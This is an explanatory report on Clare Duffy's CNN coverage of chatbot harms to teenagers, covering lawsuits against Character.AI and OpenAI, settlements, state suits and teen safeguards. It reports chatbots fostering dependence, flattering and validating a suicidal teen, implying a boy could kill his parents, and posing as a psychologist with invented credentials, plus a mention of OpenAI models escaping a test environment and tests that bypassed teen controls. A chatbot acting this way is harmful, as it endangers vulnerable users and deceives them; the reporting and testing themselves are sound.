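# Clare Duffy's CNN reporting on AI risks and chatbot harms

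## Clare Duffy's career, beat and way of reporting on AI

Clare Duffy is a technology reporter at CNN and the host of its weekly podcast *Terms of Service with Clare Duffy*. She covers social media, artificial intelligence and the big technology companies, mostly from the perspective of the people who use their products. Her AI stories are about lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for a teenager's death, AI laws, AI company executives, and deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something that did not happen.

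Duffy grew up in San Luis Obispo, California, and studied at the University of Portland and then Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism. Before CNN, she reported on footwear, apparel and banking for the Portland Business Journal. She joined CNN Business as a writer, and CNN (2025) promoted her to reporter in September 2025, citing her recent work on AI in the workforce and AI's toll on adolescent mental health. The promotion probably changed her title more than her job, since CNN (2024) had already called her a reporter covering Big Tech ten months earlier, in its statement launching the podcast.

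Duffy's two named prizes are for business stories, not AI coverage. The Newswomen's Club of New York gave her a Front Page Award for her reporting on Google's 2023 layoffs. The Northwest chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gave her first place in business reporting for a Portland story about inequities in small business lending.

### "Tech that impacts consumers"

*Duffy in tech reporting “that impacts consumers”* (Roush, 2025), published on the business journalism site Talking Biz News, excerpts a 2025 career interview that Duffy gave to Meredith Klein of "Meredith & The Media". Duffy thinks of her beat as "tech that impacts consumers", which she admits can mean a lot of different things, and she named three AI questions she was working on.

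One theme was jobs. She granted that AI could make people more efficient but added, without attributing the claim to a source, that it is "poised to take jobs away from human workers". Another was which companies lead the AI market, how they compete for talent, and which companies they buy. The last was how AI affects relationships between people. Her example was dating, where people were using AI to "level up" their game, and she left open whether the technology would connect people better or pull them apart.

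AI is only part of this beat. Style Magazine, one of the outlets that reprint her CNN stories, lists 32 of them from 2024 and 2025, and nine mention AI or ChatGPT in the headline or summary. The others cover subjects such as TikTok's possible ban, Meta's decision to drop fact-checkers, Elon Musk's running of X, layoffs at Microsoft, and a ruling that Google holds an illegal advertising monopoly. Several are about social media and children, including stories on Instagram's private accounts for teenagers and a suit by 14 attorneys general against TikTok. By the time the first chatbot suits were filed, she had been covering a very similar dispute over social media for some time. She had also reported OpenAI's concern that users might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT's human-sounding voice.

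### Companion chatbots and guardrails

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most people use chatbots as tools, for example by asking ChatGPT to explain a bill or draft a letter. Companies build companion chatbots to act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Users talk to them for the sake of the conversation, often returning to the same character day after day.

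Character.AI is the most important service in Duffy's reporting. In the October 2024 story discussed below, she explains that its users can choose among many chatbots, often versions of celebrities or fictional characters, or create their own. The replies include descriptions of facial expressions and gestures, so a conversation reads a little like a scene from a novel. The company marketed the product as "AI that feels alive". Her podcast has featured other kinds of companions, such as Friend, a necklace that listens to its wearer and chats through an app, and "grief bots", which imitate someone who has died.

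The line between a tool and a companion is not firm, since people can confide in a general-purpose chatbot too. OpenAI worried that people would treat its voice mode as a companion.

Guardrails are limits and warnings meant to stop a chatbot from producing harmful replies or to direct users to human help. Some change the chatbot's replies. For example, a company can change the model (the underlying AI system) so that under-18s are less likely to see sexual or suggestive material. Others add messages outside those replies. Character.AI had a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line when certain terms appeared, and it announced a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that users are talking to a bot. Age limits are a cruder guardrail, and Duffy found that Character.AI's website set the minimum age at 13 while Apple's app store listed the app as 17+.

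### How she builds an article

Duffy's October 2024 story, *‘There are no guardrails.’ This mom believes an AI chatbot is responsible*, is a good example of how she reports on AI. It covers Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The article opens with Garcia speaking, before identifying her or the company. The second paragraph names her, her son and the platform, and connects her belief about the cause of his death to the lawsuit. The article then gives the main allegations from the complaint, followed by one paragraph linking the case to older worries about social media.

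Duffy includes Character.AI's reply in the seventh paragraph, well before the detailed account of the boy's last months. The company would not discuss the litigation, expressed sorrow, and listed safety measures it had added over the previous six months. Duffy then adds that many of those changes came after the boy's death. This remark about timing is about as close as she comes in the piece to judging the company.

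The rest of the article covers the same events in more detail. Duffy takes the chronology from the complaint, quotes Garcia's lawyer and sets out what Garcia is seeking. The suit also names Google and Character.AI's two founders, who by then worked at Google, and Duffy includes Google's denial that it had any part in developing the product. She then lists the new safety features Character.AI announced on the day of the filing. In the final paragraphs, Garcia calls the changes "too little, too late".

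Duffy carefully attaches "alleges", "claims" or "according to the lawsuit" to nearly everything that a court would have to decide, and her own conclusion is mild. She writes that parents "may also have reason to be concerned" about AI. The article's structure favors Garcia more than its wording does, because she has the headline, the opening and the close, while the companies respond in the middle through spokespeople. The article also includes no independent source, such as a psychologist or a researcher who studies chatbots, to help readers judge what each side asserts about the cause of the death. This limitation is normal for a story written a week after the filing, but it matters for anyone who uses the article as evidence about chatbots in general.

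She uses this person-first opening mainly in features. A story about police using AI to help draft reports begins with an officer in Fort Collins, Colorado, who takes pride in his writing, and one about endangered languages begins with a young inventor from Michigan. Her company news opens more conventionally, with the layoffs in the Microsoft story and the judge's ruling in the Google story.

Many people read these articles on sites other than CNN's. CNN Newsource, the network's news service, has more than 1,000 local and international partners, which can run CNN stories. The Garcia story, for instance, appeared on the site of KRDO, a television station in Colorado, with the line "By Clare Duffy, CNN" at the top and a CNN wire notice at the bottom. Those two marks identify a syndicated copy as hers. Headlines are less reliable, because local sites can change them or get them wrong. Style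 Magazine, for example, has her report on YouTube guessing users' ages under a headline about a Daniel Day-Lewis film.

### The podcast

CNN released a trailer for *Terms of Service* on October 30, 2024, and the first two episodes on November 12. One was about sexual deepfakes and the other about parents who post their children's lives online. New episodes come out on Tuesdays and run from about 18 to 42 minutes. The show missed only one Tuesday between January 2025 and the start of September 2026, although at least four of the episodes in that period repeated older conversations.

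In the feed description for *Terms of Service with Clare Duffy*, CNN criticizes the "overblown hype — and fear" around new technology. It promises explanations that need no engineering degree and encouragement to try new tools "without getting played by them". The show aims to give consumer advice, on the assumption that listeners will use the technology in some form. An episode usually has one guest, who explains a subject and then offers tips. The first deepfake episode came with a list of services that help people get explicit images taken down. Duffy sometimes reports on location. She spent two episodes on the Fort Collins police, rode through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo with one of the company's executives, and visited a Brooklyn middle school a year after New York banned phones in schools.

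Guests on the show range from academics and lawyers to CNN colleagues and the heads of companies whose products are being discussed. When an episode has only one guest, the opposing view often appears in a later episode. The inventor of the Friend necklace made his case for AI relationships in December 2025, and five weeks later Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, advised parents on the dangers of chatbots.

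By September 1, 2026, CNN had put 95 items in the podcast's feed: 93 regular episodes, the trailer and a bonus from another podcast. In the table, an AI episode is one whose title mentions AI, a chatbot or a deepfake. Reruns count as episodes.

| Period | Regular episodes | AI episodes by title | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 12 to December 31, 2024 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 2025 | 51 | 16 | 31% |
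| January 1 to September 1, 2026 | 35 | 11 | 31% |
| Total | 93 | 29 | 31% |

In the summer of 2025, six of eight consecutive titles named AI, a burst that the yearly figures don't show. Counting only titles that name AI also misses six episodes that are plainly about it according to CNN's descriptions, including ones on grief bots, fake war footage and personalized pricing. Including them brings the total to 35 of 93, or 38%. Adding the five episodes on self-driving cars and facial recognition, which also depend on AI, would give 40. By any of these counts, AI is the podcast's largest single subject but accounts for less than half of its episodes. Other episodes cover passwords, solar panels, sports betting, fitness trackers and the safety of flying.

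Of the 29 episodes, the largest group covers fakes and scams, followed closely by jobs and investments. Only two discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control. In February 2026 Duffy asked Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, whether AI might threaten humanity's existence. In August she and the researcher Steven Adler discussed an incident in which, according to CNN's summary, two OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and hacked another company.

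### Her own views and her sources' views

Readers can easily mistake other people's words for Duffy's. "There are no guardrails" is Garcia's phrase, and Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, described AI as "social media on steroids". Podcast titles are often questions for the guest to answer. Duffy mostly gives her own opinions when someone else interviews her, as Klein did in 2025 and as happened twice more on her own feed that year.

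CNN anchor Omar Jimenez hosted the podcast in Duffy's place for its first anniversary, on November 11, 2025. He asked her how the show began, how hosting it had changed her technology habits, and what she hoped to do in its second year.

She said much more about AI itself on December 30, in CNN's *The Year in News* (2025), a conversation with fellow CNN hosts Audie Cornish and Sanjay Gupta. She said the biggest story of the year was that people had made AI part of everyday life and had begun forming relationships with it. She called the mental health implications "huge", especially for children. In the Klein interview, she had instead talked about AI as a helper in relationships between people.

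Duffy was also openly skeptical of the AI industry. When Cornish contrasted promises that AI will be the greatest thing ever with predictions that it will bring collapse within a few years, Duffy answered that "part of the point is just to paralyze people into doing nothing". Drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting about OpenAI, she argued that AI's present course is not inevitable and that a smaller or slower rollout might be better for people and the environment. She said companies need enormous resources for their data centers, and that talk of national security and economic necessity helps them get those resources. She saw a wide gap between promises such as curing cancer and what the companies had delivered by then.

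This account of motives explains the promises better than the warnings. A company that wants to build data centers has an obvious reason to promise cures, but many of the people who warn of disaster aren't trying to build any. The incident she discussed with Adler eight months later also gave the warnings a more concrete basis than a white paper.

She was pessimistic about deepfakes. She thought that even if OpenAI, Google and Meta require consent before anyone's face can appear in a video, somebody else will offer the same tool without that requirement, which she called "a game of the lowest common denominator". She expected live impersonation on video calls to be the next step in 2026, such as a fake grandchild who seems to be in trouble or a fake chief executive asking an assistant for a password. She also brought up "reality apathy", the idea that people who cannot tell real from fake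 stop caring and believe whatever suits them. She credited the idea to the experts who study it, even though she was talking informally with colleagues.

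## The families' case against Character.AI and OpenAI

Duffy has covered the families' claims in three lawsuits. Megan Garcia filed a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Two Texas families sued the same company that December, alleging harm to a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and the Texas families in January 2026, so no jury weighed those claims. The Raine case is still open.

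The families make much the same argument in all three suits. They say the companies designed their chatbots to create attachment and that the chatbots failed to respond properly when young users showed signs of self-harm. They conclude that the companies are liable, as they would be for any other defective product.

### Attachment by design

Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. Garcia alleges that within months he was spending much more time alone in his bedroom and had quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. His parents restricted his screen time and sometimes took his phone away. But Garcia told Duffy that when she first heard about the chatbot, she thought it was something like a video game. She didn't know how long the conversations were, or that many were sexually explicit.

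The New York Times reported the suit first, and other outlets covered its legal claims more fully than Duffy did. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) goes through the 126-page complaint claim by claim. Garcia's lawyers rely on the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a conversational program with human intelligence, and argue that minors are especially prone to it. They allege that Character.AI chose humanlike features "intended to convince customers that C.AI bots are real". Duffy's interview added the parent's side, including how little Garcia understood about the app while her son was using it. Garcia criticized chatbot design again in Senate testimony in September 2025, objecting to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

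The Texas families describe an attachment to the app that turned a child against his parents. *An autistic teen's parents say Character.AI said it was OK to kill them* reports that the 17-year-old, J.F., began using it at 15 without his parents' knowledge. They allege that he stopped talking almost entirely, lost twenty pounds in a few months, and hit and bit them when they tried to cut his screen time. The complaint includes a screenshot of a bot responding to those limits by mentioning children who kill their parents after years of abuse. The bot expressed some understanding of why this happens and added, "I just have no hope for your parents." The message is disturbing, but less explicit than the headline suggests. Duffy's own wording, that the bot "implied" he could kill them, is more accurate. The 11-year-old, B.R., allegedly downloaded the app at nine and encountered sexual content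 on it for almost two years.

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a companion. Duffy reports in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide* that he began using it in September 2024 for schoolwork, music and Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and within months was writing to it about his anxiety. His parents allege that ChatGPT took the place of his family and friends. After he described his relationship with his brother, it sent a reply that ended "Still listening. Still your friend." His parents blame the product's agreeableness and argue that it "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he wrote.

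If the Raines are right, the problem extends well beyond companion chatbots. Duffy's story also includes Altman's estimate that less than 1% of ChatGPT users have an unhealthy relationship with it. OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users at the time, and 1% of them would be seven million people.

### Signs of self-harm

Garcia alleges that her son told a Character.AI bot about suicidal thoughts and that the bot kept the conversation going. She told Duffy that no pop-up with a crisis line appeared. In the last messages before his death, the bot urged him to "come home". The excerpts are mixed, though, because the bot also wrote "You can't do that!" in the exchange Garcia found most damning.

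In the Texas case, J.F.'s parents allege that bots told him how to hurt himself and that one posed as a psychologist. CNN found several "psychologist" and "therapist" bots on the site. When asked for its credentials, one gave a made-up educational history and specialty training, though disclaimers above and below the chat warned that none of it was real. This is the only evidence in the four stories that CNN gathered by testing a product. It supports the complaint about fake therapists, but it can't show what happened to J.F.

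The Raines make the most specific allegation about missed warnings. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, while ChatGPT brought up the word or subject 1,275 times. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations much as it already blocks requests for copyrighted material.

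OpenAI partly conceded this step when a spokesperson told Duffy that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". This admission is probably the most useful company statement in the four stories, and Bloomberg Law's report from the same day included OpenAI's condolences but not the admission. It makes the family's account of failing guardrails more plausible, though it doesn't settle what happened in Raine's chats.

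### A chatbot as a defective product

Garcia and the Raines both invoke strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product without requiring the family to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Garcia's lawyers claimed two defects, an unsafe design and a failure to warn. To show that a safer design was possible, they listed alternatives such as a subscription fee to keep children out, in-app warnings, fewer humanlike features, and parental controls.

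Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Miller and Lennett that this would be difficult. Courts have historically reserved the word "product" for physical things, and they hesitate to blame self-harm on anything close to speech, such as a film or a video game. Calo thought claims of unfair and deceptive trade practices had a better chance.

All three suits seek unspecified damages. The orders they request differ more.

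| Suit | Orders the families sought | What the chatbot's maker told CNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia, October 2024 | Warnings that the product is unsuitable for minors, content filters, limits on using minors' data | No comment on the litigation; "heartbroken"; new safety measures over six months |
| Texas families, December 2024 | Removal of the platform until the company cures its dangers, limits on minors' data, warnings | No comment on the litigation; aims to be "engaging and safe"; a separate model for teenagers |
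| Raine, August 2025 | Age verification for every user, parental controls, an end to chats that mention self-harm, quarterly independent audits | Condolences; reviewing the filing; safeguards may weaken in long chats |

The Texas families asked for the most drastic remedy, but the Raines' list of demands would probably change the industry more because it resembles a set of regulations. The companies made some of these changes without a court order. OpenAI added parental controls, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18.

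### The comparison with social media

Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, which has also sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and Discord on behalf of families. In his interview with Duffy, he called AI "social media on steroids" but said there was "nothing social about this engagement", because Character.AI itself had created the material Setzer received.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. A social network can argue that somebody else wrote a harmful post, but a company whose own model generated the reply would find that argument much harder to make. Calo did not think the law would protect Character.AI.

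In March 2026, in the older line of cases, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a young woman, known only as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. The jurors awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The companies had denied that their services caused her condition. The jury decided that addictive design features had substantially contributed to it, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026).

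Duffy devoted a podcast episode to the verdict on March 31, *How a Landmark Verdict Could Reshape Social Media* (2026). CNN described the decision as a possible "roadmap for thousands of similar cases". Nicki Petrossi, host of the podcast *Scrolling 2 Death*, and Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety group Heat Initiative, joined her to discuss what the verdict could mean for children. The episode had no guest from the companies. Duffy was also a guest on an episode of another CNN podcast, *Is This Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment?*, along with one of the many other plaintiffs suing social media companies.

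The verdict against Meta and Google supports the first step of the families' argument against chatbot makers, because it shows that a jury can accept design as a cause of psychological harm even when the defendant points to other causes. It helps less with the second step, since the chatbot suits are also about particular sentences a program wrote, which raises the free-speech questions again. Both companies vowed to appeal. Meta maintained that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

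### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

The two sides disagree most about causation. Garcia's lawyers relied on how quickly Setzer declined after he started using the app, on his therapist's assessment that addiction was causing the decline, and on his final conversation. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a teenager who is already struggling may turn to a chatbot for that reason. The therapist's assessment is better evidence, but the defendants never had to answer it at trial.

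OpenAI answered the Raines in court in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT".

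The first of these points is weaker than it sounds, because referring Raine to help in some replies doesn't contradict the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him in others. If both sides' counts are correct, ChatGPT referred him to help about once for every dozen times it mentioned suicide, though this ratio is rough because a referral may itself mention suicide. The referrals may even be an example of the failure OpenAI conceded in August, in which a safeguard works in some messages and not in others.

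Raine's earlier risk factors are a more serious objection because they offer another explanation for his death, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Character.AI's failure to warn was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not its only cause, and the Los Angeles jury applied a similar idea to social media. Guardrails also exist largely for people who already have suicidal thoughts. The chat logs can't show what Raine would have done if the conversations had ended early.

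Duffy's Raine story appeared three months before OpenAI's reply, so it includes the company's concession but not its defense. Her January 2026 settlement story mentions the suits against OpenAI in one sentence and also leaves out the company's denial. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report on the same news, includes the denial. Readers who use Duffy's stories for the dispute over causation will also need OpenAI's filing.

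### The free-speech defense

Before anyone argued about causation, Character.AI had asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida refused on May 21, 2025, as the law firm Akin explains in *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

Judge Conway's ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", according to the Associated Press text in Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive that output, and let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations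 are true, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died.

Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment bars Garcia's suit, just as it has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The company's argument has some force, because people read a chatbot's output as words, and a rule that makes companies pay for harmful sentences could reach novels and films. The families' best answer is to focus on missing features such as warnings and age checks, which a court could order without deciding which sentences a bot may produce.

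Duffy's Raine story came out three months after the ruling but doesn't mention it, describing the Character.AI cases only as ongoing. This is an important omission for readers trying to judge the Raines' chances. Bloomberg Law put the ruling in the second paragraph of its own Raine report.

### What the settlement decided

A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

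CNN ran at least two versions of Duffy's report. In the first, Bergman and Character.AI declined to comment, and the settlement terms were unavailable. About a week later, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* added a joint statement by the company and Bergman's firm that credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. Garcia had dismissed the company's first changes, and it had gone much further since then, but the negotiations may also help explain the praise.

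The settlement leaves open whether Character.AI's chatbots caused a death, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. A company might settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid years of legal fees and the release of internal documents. Without knowing the settlement amount, outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Google's reasons for settling are equally unclear, as it had told Duffy in 2024 that it and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies". The settlement also left the free-speech question with only one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

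### The cases since January 2026

The dispute over causation has moved to California. In late January a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Progress has been slow, and in August Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

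State governments have taken up many of the families' complaints. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. The attorneys general also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Private individuals filed four more suits in San Francisco the same week.

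The states have chosen roughly the route Calo recommended in 2024. An attorney general who argues that OpenAI misled consumers does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused one particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. States have also recently succeeded with child-safety claims against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly all of them, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

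Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. After such a sale, people with earlier claims generally have to collect from whatever money the bankrupt company has left, not from the buyer. On December 2 the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets. Google's 2024 deal to rehire the founders and license the technology was worth $2.7 billion. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

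The sale also revives a demand in the first two suits for limits on what the company does with children's data. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. Character.AI has promised not to transfer under-18 accounts or associated data to the buyer. But it will transfer its AI models, and it did not say in its announcement whether it had trained them on minors' conversations.

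Duffy does not appear to have covered the October state suits or the bankruptcy, although syndicated copies of her stories are easy to miss.

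## The companies' case for safeguards and AI companions

While the lawsuits moved through the courts, the companies changed their products. OpenAI gave parents some control over their teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in September 2025 and launched a teen mode the following August. Meta announced controls on its AI characters in October 2025. Both companies were counting on safeguards to make a chatbot acceptable for teenagers. Character.AI had tried the same approach for about a year before it gave up and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

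Duffy wrote little of CNN's news coverage of these changes. Her colleague Lisa Eadicicco wrote the stories on Character.AI and Meta, and Duffy doesn't appear to have a bylined article on ChatGPT's parental controls. Duffy's work is more useful on the underlying argument, and includes an April 2025 article about advice that minors avoid companion chatbots altogether, as well as podcast interviews with the inventor of an AI companion and with a campaigner who advises parents about chatbots.

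### The argument for letting teenagers in

OpenAI makes the fullest case in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The company argues that AI will shape teenagers' future, so keeping them from it until 18 would be like telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. It accepts that access must come with protections built for their age, and wants parents to hear about serious danger while teenagers keep some privacy.

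A ban also has drawbacks. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Racquel Gibson, a math teacher in Miami, points out that not every student has someone at home who can help with homework. Those students would lose a tutor. Some teenagers would probably lie about their age or move to a less careful service, and would then have no teen safeguards.

The nine-in-ten figure is weaker support than it looks, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for algebra can also confide in it. Adam Raine, for example, first used it for schoolwork.

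### Character.AI's change of mind

When Duffy reported on Character.AI in April 2025, the company was still defending teenagers' access. In *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps*, she quotes a spokesperson who conceded that the company's controls were imperfect but said they were constantly improving. The spokesperson also said that teenagers used such platforms in "incredibly positive ways". Besides the crisis-line pop-up, the company had added technology to keep sensitive content from teenagers. Parents could opt for a weekly email listing their child's screen time and most-used characters.

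Tests that autumn suggested these measures left a lot of harmful material in place. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a family advocacy group, had researchers talk to 50 Character.AI bots for 50 hours on accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The researchers were adults checking for risks, so an ordinary teenager's rate could be quite different.

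Character.AI announced its ban on October 29. Eadicicco reported in *After a wave of lawsuits, Character.AI will no longer let teens chat* that under-18s would have a two-hour limit until November 25 and then lose back-and-forth conversations. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company also promised new age checks and said recent news reports and questions from regulators had prompted the decision.

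Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company would have made the change eventually anyway. Asked about long, open-ended chats, which had been the company's main product, Anand said, "We don't know whether they're good or bad," according to the Deccan Herald. Character.AI was also under legal pressure, so the ban doesn't prove that filtering had failed. But the company that chose to stop had more experience than almost anyone at filtering companion chats for teenagers.

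Some teenagers took the loss hard. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who used the app "for comfort when I can't talk to my friends or therapist". Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that some children might feel as if a best friend had died. Halpern asked parents to treat the following weeks as a vulnerable time.

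### ChatGPT's parental controls and age estimation

ChatGPT's parental controls work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours, switch off features such as voice mode and image generation, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) explained that, from the start, teenagers could turn the controls off. Consumer Reports noted that the parent is told if this happens, but that a child can also open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in.

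OpenAI added age estimation in January 2026, partly to catch teenagers who claim to be adults. It uses a model to place likely minors under the teen protections, based on signals such as account age, hours of use and conversation topics. Adults wrongly classified as minors can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT's New Age Detection System Includes 'Selfie' Verification*. Age estimation should be a real improvement on asking for a birthdate, which the researchers in Duffy's April 2025 story said teenagers could easily fake.

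ChatGPT for Teens, a mode OpenAI launched in August 2026, goes further by trying to limit attachment. Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Altman had called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people, Fortune (2026) reported. His remark is hard to reconcile with the estimate in Duffy's Raine story that less than 1% of users have an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT, unless the problem is concentrated among the young or Altman considers much of the overreliance harmless.

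The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for parents. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

| Protection | What the testers did after the launch | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parental alerts | Discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new linked accounts | No alerts |
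| Age estimation | Posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, with about 1,000 prompts over seven days | No account moved to the teen mode |
| Study Hours, when chats start in a tutoring mode | Deleted the "@study" tag from a message | ChatGPT completed every assignment |
| Quiet Hours | Changed the device's time zone | The block no longer applied |
| Break reminders | Ran nearly 2,000 prompts | Two reminders |
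| Limits on romance and sex | Asked for romantic or sexual roleplay | ChatGPT refused, but played a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?" |

The age-estimation result is the most damaging, because every other teen protection depends on ChatGPT identifying the user as a teenager. Testers told the chatbot they were 13, and it acknowledged this in its replies, but the account's settings didn't change. But they tried only several accounts for a week, so the test can't show how often the system identifies real teenagers.

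The alert result is more open to dispute. OpenAI told Common Sense that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts were newer than that. Others were older and still produced no alerts, although Common Sense doesn't say how many. On one account that testers had used for weeks, ChatGPT sent two alerts after the launch, one for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) implies a failure rate of more than 99%, which is misleading because many of those prompts concerned conditions that the alerts don't cover, and the two alerts would have told a parent about both problems. The gap that should worry parents is that a teenager's first disclosure on an account with no such history may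 not trigger an alert.

Psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a referral to help. After ChatGPT's teen mode launched, the share of its replies naming a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The teen mode may not have caused either change, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. Common Sense's reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound.

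OpenAI disputed the findings. Common Sense campaigns for children's online safety, but had also helped advise OpenAI on the 2025 parental controls.

### Meta's AI characters

Meta's controls followed two embarrassing reports. Duffy's April 2025 article mentions a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with minors. Meta called the findings "manufactured" but restricted such conversations. In August, Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as quoted in CNET's *Parents Soon Can Block Their Kids from Interacting with AI Chatbots* (2025).

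That October, Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) described parental controls planned for early 2026. Parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see the topics their teenagers discussed. Teenagers could talk only to a limited set of characters, on subjects such as education and sports, Eadicicco wrote in *Instagram will soon let parents stop teens from chatting with AI characters*. But parents would not be able to switch off Meta's general AI assistant, Fortune (2025) noted.

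An off switch for parents doesn't really address the guidelines, because the scandal was about what Meta had allowed its chatbots to do. A child whose parents never open the settings depends entirely on the company's choices. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those for chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

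### The Friend necklace and the case for companionship

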